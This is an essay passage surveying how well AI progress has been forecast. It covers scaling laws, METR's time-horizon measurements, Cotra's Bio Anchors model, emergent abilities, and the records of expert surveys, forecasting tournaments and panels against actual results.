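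OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a simpler law, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training. Its researchers estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from small models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then set *C* to GPT-4's value. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

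OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working code on the HumanEval test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method needs smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extend, so it is least useful for abilities that no existing model has.

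OpenAI kept its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell why its predictions worked so well. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar attempt that failed. The extrapolation was meant to predict the scale at which one training set-up would overtake another, but the estimate was more than ten times too high.

### The time horizon

A loss of 1.94 means little to most people. METR instead estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, using a method that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The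 model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner, and it cannot do every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a program must be able to check the result.

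If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which is 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. After two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours at the faster rate and about 11 hours at the slower one.

METR's own data support both rates, depending on the starting year. The next table uses figures from a January 2026 update by METR (2026).

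| Trend since | Doubling time | Time from one hour to eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

The choice of tasks matters as well. Before METR revised its task list, its doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

The growth rate is still more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times, some of which are only estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. This is expected because if every human time is twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles too and the growth rate stays the same.

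A less regular error could distort the rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models passed through the easier range while progress seemed to speed up. Later in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of more than five hours, again doubling in less than four months, so the easier range can't be the whole explanation.

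By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

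### Bio Anchors, a forecast built from trends

None of these trends gives a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Bio Anchors", a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, tried to calculate a date by combining several trends. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Since nobody knew, Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates based on comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. The largest estimate, about 10^45 operations, counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.

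Cotra then projected the "effective compute" a developer could afford by multiplying three quantities: how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much more efficiently algorithms would use it. The forecast date for AGI is when effective compute reaches the requirement, and Cotra's estimates centred on the 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) used a review by John Crox and data from Epoch AI to compare the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened. The forecasts of spending and the price of computation were quite close, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. The model left out the increasing length of training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year. It was actually about 200%, so the same computation became three times as useful each year.

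Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold the model implied. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in the model at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long covering that distance would take at constant rates.

| Rates used | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Actual computation, forecast algorithms | 4.7 times | 18 |
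| Forecast computation, actual algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both as they turned out | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes nine of the ten years of error. Cotra's own date was later than these calculations imply, partly because Cotra expected spending growth to slow.

The estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That implies progress of about 68% a year. Cotra reduced the figure because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark but not at an AGI that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found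 most of the possible improvements.

Cotra had warned that this input had the least research behind it, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised the model for using single values for inputs like this one. A range of values would have widened the range of dates.

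Supporters of trend-based forecasting can fairly say that the method worked and one number was wrong. When Crox put the actual growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. That agrees with many current forecasts, but agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than an observed outcome. Nobody yet knows whether any of the biological comparisons gives the right requirement. One bad input can also ruin the forecast of a model that multiplies growth rates over decades, even if the other inputs are good.

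### Why the most important discoveries may be unpredictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, objected to Bio Anchors because a new kind of method could make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks nothing so drastic has happened yet. He counts only one sharp bend in the trends since 2020. It came in time horizons around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering. But Yudkowsky's objection is one case of a more general argument.

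The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. His reason was that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's discovery in detail would already have made it.

Popper's argument works against predicting what a discovery will be, but it is much weaker against predicting that discoveries will continue at a certain rate. Algorithms improved by roughly a factor of three each year, and a forecaster could have extended that trend without knowing what the later improvements would be. Popper himself allowed that some social predictions are possible. But the content of a discovery matters a good deal to anyone preparing for it, and a government cannot tell from the rate of algorithmic progress whether the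 next model will be better at translation or at breaking into computers.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but when two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps less by telling people about a fire than by creating common knowledge of it, which makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no such signal for AGI, because after each new result respectable people could still say that AGI was decades away.

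Yudkowsky also doubted that researchers can see their field's future even when it is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. At a conference in 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. That prediction was correct, but programs passed 90% only about six months after the deadline.

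The reaction to another METR report in November 2026 fits Yudkowsky's account quite well. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some prominent researchers became much more alarmed. But Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that the report "is missing too much". A trend line could serve as a fire alarm only if people agreed beforehand what reading would count as an alarm.

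### Rutherford and Szilard

People who doubt foresight often cite a speech that the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave in September 1933. Rutherford, who had done more than anyone to explain the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he thought of the chain reaction.

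Rutherford had good reasons for his view. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing charged particles at them. Nuclei repel these particles, so nearly all of them miss, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard considered neutrons instead, which have no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of splittings would double with each generation, and the 80th generation alone would split about 10^24 atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

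A chart of energy yields in 1933 would have supported Rutherford. Szilard was right because he thought about a mechanism that no existing experiment used. But he didn't know which element would work, spent years considering the wrong ones, and could not have given a date. The German discovery of uranium fission was more than five years away. He foresaw a possibility and how serious it was. That was less than a forecast, but it was enough to make him worry about secrecy before almost anyone else.

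The story is also easy to overuse, since people tend to remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. It shows that an expert can be badly wrong about the near future, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. The historian John Jenkin has also argued that Rutherford privately took atomic energy more seriously than his speech suggests.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

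*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, points out that a language model's loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not. Companies can justify spending millions on a larger model because they know the loss will fall, yet they don't know what the model will be able to do. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got about 8% and the version with 175 billion got about 80%.

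Ganguli and co-authors also worried about abilities that nobody thinks to test. They asked a language model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task it was not built for. The model could make crude predictions, which showed racial bias.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many similar jumps. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. If such abilities are common, a lab can't know before training whether its next model will have a dangerous one.

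Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers' choice of score often creates the jump. Suppose five models of increasing size are each given a sum with a ten-digit answer. Each model has a fixed probability, *p*, of getting any one digit right, so it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
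|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 85% | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |

The share of correct digits rises by ten points from each model to the next. But if only whole answers count, the score is almost zero for three models and then leaps. A short test makes the leap look even more sudden, because Model 1 would most likely get none of 50 sums right.

Schaeffer and co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

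Wei replied that users often need a completely correct answer, so the jump is real for people affected by the model. An accountant can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten, and a computer intrusion fails if its last step fails.

Both sides are partly right. Schaeffer and co-authors' point helps forecasters, because someone who had measured per-digit accuracy for the first three models could have extended the trend to 85% and 95%, raised each figure to the tenth power, and predicted the leap. But they would have needed to know in advance that addition was the ability to measure, and how many steps had to go right.

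### Predicting results on particular tests

Researchers have since tried to forecast "downstream" performance, meaning performance on tasks other than predicting text. Scores on multiple-choice exams are surprisingly hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a follow-up by Schaeffer and a larger group, traces the difficulty to the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers correctly because it gives the right option a probability of 30% and no other option more than 25%. A larger model gives the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%, so it answers incorrectly despite being better at recognising the right answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every wrong option will change, and the loss does not contain that information.

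The record across many tasks is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published results and found that task scores followed the loss in a simple, predictable way only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is consistent with this finding, since OpenAI controlled every detail of its smaller runs and left out the problems it could not extrapolate. Outsiders have a much harder job because they must compare models that different companies trained in different ways.

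### Which abilities, and when

The two views differ mainly on whether a smooth overall measure can be used to predict which abilities will appear, and when. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on METR's first results, gives an example of the difficulty. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the trend in speech recognition to make a reasonable guess at the 2015 scores, but nothing in that trend would have suggested that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

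METR tried to solve this by putting many tasks on one scale, but the scale still hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well AI agents did on the company's own research. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, success was about ten points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, so a gain of 22 or 23 points equals roughly two doublings of task length in seven months. That is close to METR's recent rate, which suggests that the trend carries over to real work.

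The overall figure is much less useful for predicting progress on particular jobs, and a manager who knew only that figure could not have guessed which ones AI would take over first. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The level of performance is also far lower than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected. His measure demands more reliability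 and covers fewer months than the calculation above, so both results can be correct. Progress on real work may be about as fast as on the benchmark when someone checks the agents' work, and slower when people want to leave the agents alone.

Tasks that require judgement may be a separate problem. METR's November update included tasks whose success couldn't be checked automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved their models in coding and mathematics largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which is harder to do for choosing a research direction. A trend built from checkable tasks can't show when models will get good at the others, where the length of the task may matter less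 than the lack of a clear answer.

A trend can give a rough date for an ability if someone has named it, a program can check for it, and today's models sometimes show it. Many worrying abilities meet these conditions, including most kinds of computer intrusion. Sarma and colleagues reasonably trust trends in computation and investment more than dates for AGI, and they want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends. The doubters have a stronger case about abilities that nobody has thought to measure and about changes in the trend itself.

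AI's effect on AI research is the most important possible change of that kind, and people did foresee it in Szilard's sense. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the Bio Anchors model with a term for AI that improves AI, which moved the model's central date from 2053 to 2043. But forecasters who knew the mechanism still did not know when it would start to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that even METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

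## How past forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and forecasts like Simon's gave AI researchers a lasting reputation for overconfidence. Since about 2020, however, AI has usually improved faster on tests than researchers or professional forecasters expected, although forecasters have overestimated other things, such as the public's interest in AI.

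### Early polls

Most of Simon's colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. Hardly any said ten years or less, and the most common answer was more than fifty, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

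Even enthusiasts sometimes underestimated how soon AI would gain particular abilities. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a machine an even chance of passing a third-grade exam, for nine-year-olds, by 2030. By 2025, AI systems were performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave this an even chance by 2040. The mean was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very distant ones. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended AGI conferences and probably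 expected such machines sooner than most. The median for those 29 was 2050.

It is too early to tell how accurate those dates are, but the respondents also said which methods they thought would contribute most. They could choose several, and 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. Frontier labs now rely on neural networks and large datasets, and neural networks were starting to win image-recognition contests at about the time of the survey.

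### What AI researchers told Grace

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led three surveys that put nearly the same questions to people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, 21% of those contacted. About 740 people answered the second in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six venues instead of two and received 2,778 answers, a response rate of 15%.

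Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Machines can do this better and more cheaply than people | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

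The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey by another group in late 2019, which also gave 2060. Among the few people both groups had surveyed, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about human-level AI only after the public had seen how well language models worked.

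The two rows of the table describe almost the same event, but their dates are 77, 104 and 69 years apart. Doubts about adoption should not explain these gaps, because respondents were instructed in both questions to consider only what was feasible, though some may have ignored the instruction. Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers before the one about occupations, and thinking about real jobs may make automation seem harder.

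Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents when a milestone would become 50% likely, and the other half how likely it would be after a fixed number of years. In 2023, the first method put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, and the second put them 34 years away. The widely cited date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which method is more accurate. The 17-year gap between the methods is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey. Forecasts probably did move earlier, because even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

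### The milestones

Grace's respondents also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay for a high-school class. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these dates with events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. They expected six milestones too early and six too late, and AI missed only one of the dates by which they had been 90% sure it would succeed, the one for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

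This success depends partly on how one combines the answers. Alexander used the median respondent's date for the history essay, 2023, and judged it exactly right. The averaged curve that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 gives 2026 for the same milestone, which would be about three years late.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander checked, all of them earlier than predicted. Eight came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of happening. Some had happened before the survey. An AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but three years later the respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. Respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master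 first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. They might say five to ten years for any task that seems moderately hard, no matter when they are asked. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If nobody did, the dates would have stayed the same unless there was real news. The median milestone's date moved three years later. This habit would explain how similar people using similar reasoning could look very accurate in 2016 and very inaccurate in 2022. Language models learned to do many moderately hard tasks around 2022, about six years after the first survey but only months after the second.

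Forecasts about mathematics changed the most. The 2016 respondents expected AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals in about 43 years. By 2022 the median date had moved 29 years earlier. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Respondents put this 27 years away, further than any of the other 38 tasks.

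In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. This did not fully meet the milestone, which requires an AI to solve the problem without further human input, because by his own account Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work. But AI came very close within about three years, when researchers had expected the milestone to take almost three decades.

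### The persuasion tournament

Researchers in the Grace surveys had little practice at forecasting, and nobody scored them individually. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more careful exercise. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

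Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on well-known tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
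| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens gives a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a score of 0.84, which is only slightly better. A forecast of 50% would have given 0.25, a far better score than either.

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed all four, so the errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

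Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology, after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In these examples, experts expected more progress than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

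*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores. Their predictions were too low in both the first contest, which began in 2021, and the second, for 2023. In the second contest, AI experts predicted even lower scores than the forecasters did.

The average participant in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend. However, the comparison covers all 38 questions, and many of those asked about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions but would have been completely wrong about the Mathematical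 Olympiad.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in the tournament were more worried than superforecasters about long-term dangers from AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, even with rewards for good arguments. The resolved questions did not show which group to believe, because participants with accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long term than the rest. This result does not support judging forecasts of AGI by the forecaster's short-term record.

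### An expert panel overtaken by events

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asks leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists for new forecasts every month, alongside about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

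The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The median for 2030 was about 20%. The Riemann hypothesis was proved about a year after Murphy and colleagues published their report.

The forecasts still have no official answer. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to design the panel, explained the detailed rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, took seven years to go from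 publication to recognition. If recognition takes as long this time, the official answer for 2030 will be "no", and an expert who gave that date a very low probability will score well despite being surprised by the proof.

Mayland had given 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland was unsure whether to take this seriously but decided to give it some weight. A rival company's model helped to solve one within two years. Outsiders may have discounted statements from people inside frontier labs too heavily, since those people can see unreleased models. However, one good guess is not enough to show that executives are reliable forecasters.

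In late 2025 the panel also forecast scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast for 2026 was much too low. But a reader pointed out that that set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

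The forecasts for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, are easier to misread because they cover only its first three tiers. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Such a model would presumably do well on the easier tiers too, but the forecasts can only be checked against scores on those tiers.

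In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed a few others, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Faulty problems can lower a good model's score, so the corrections may explain part of any rise in scores from before that date to after it.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point gave only a 4% chance that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be 90% or more by the end of 2026 (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). The question's terms allow a revised benchmark of comparable difficulty, so the traders will probably prove wrong by a wide margin when the market closes on 31 December.

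### Choosing which trend to extend

Some forecasters trusted the trend but still went wrong because they chose the slower of two trends. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, under the stricter standard that a model must succeed 80% of the time. The longest measured until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' forecast still has a few weeks to run, but the public's is already too low.

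An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is slightly more than one doubling, which is close to METR's average rate since 2019. If the 80% horizon instead grew as fast as the 50% horizon has since 2023, it would reach nearly six hours by December. The experts' median is consistent with extending the long-run trend and ignoring the recent one.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "Bio Anchors" report, underestimated AI progress in a January 2026 forecast. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes the mistake in detail and gives the calculations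 that Cotra could have used.

| Doubling time taken from | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (212 days) | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 (118 days) | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone (about 3.5 months) | 54 hours |

Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and raised the result slightly in case progress had sped up. Cotra later thought it would have been better to extrapolate from only the previous year. But a single year contains few models, and a forecaster who always relies on the latest year will overshoot whenever faster progress returns to normal. The measurement was also very uncertain, because METR had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours and had timed people on five of them. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

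### Forecasts that came close

The clearest evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted AI results for 2025. Epoch AI then compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
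| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

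Three of the five benchmark forecasts were within eight points of the result or its equivalent, although several scores more than doubled during the year. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

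The forecasters were least accurate about revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an outdated number for OpenAI. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct total gives only about $19 billion. Among those who gave an 80% confidence range, only 58% had a range that contained the actual revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

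Forecasters also had mixed success predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for computer security would rise, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many had doubted that models would soon give useful help to people with little training in biology.

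These forecasters were not typical, since AI Digest found them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Enthusiasm alone does not seem to explain how well they did, because those who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the AI research benchmarks at least as well as those who expected them sooner. Accuracy about the next year's scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

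Forecasters in an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, made errors in both directions. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions about AI had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias because the errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures.

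The errors about computing power matter less than they might seem to. Some of the questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which scientists use for simulations rather than training AI. Similarly, the number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing.

The Metaculus forecasts were only slightly useful. About 70% of them were better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was much worse than the average for similar questions on the site, despite prize money. Forecasts for about two years ahead were no worse than forecasts for less than a year ahead, so the short-term questions were apparently hard too.

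### People who expected fast progress

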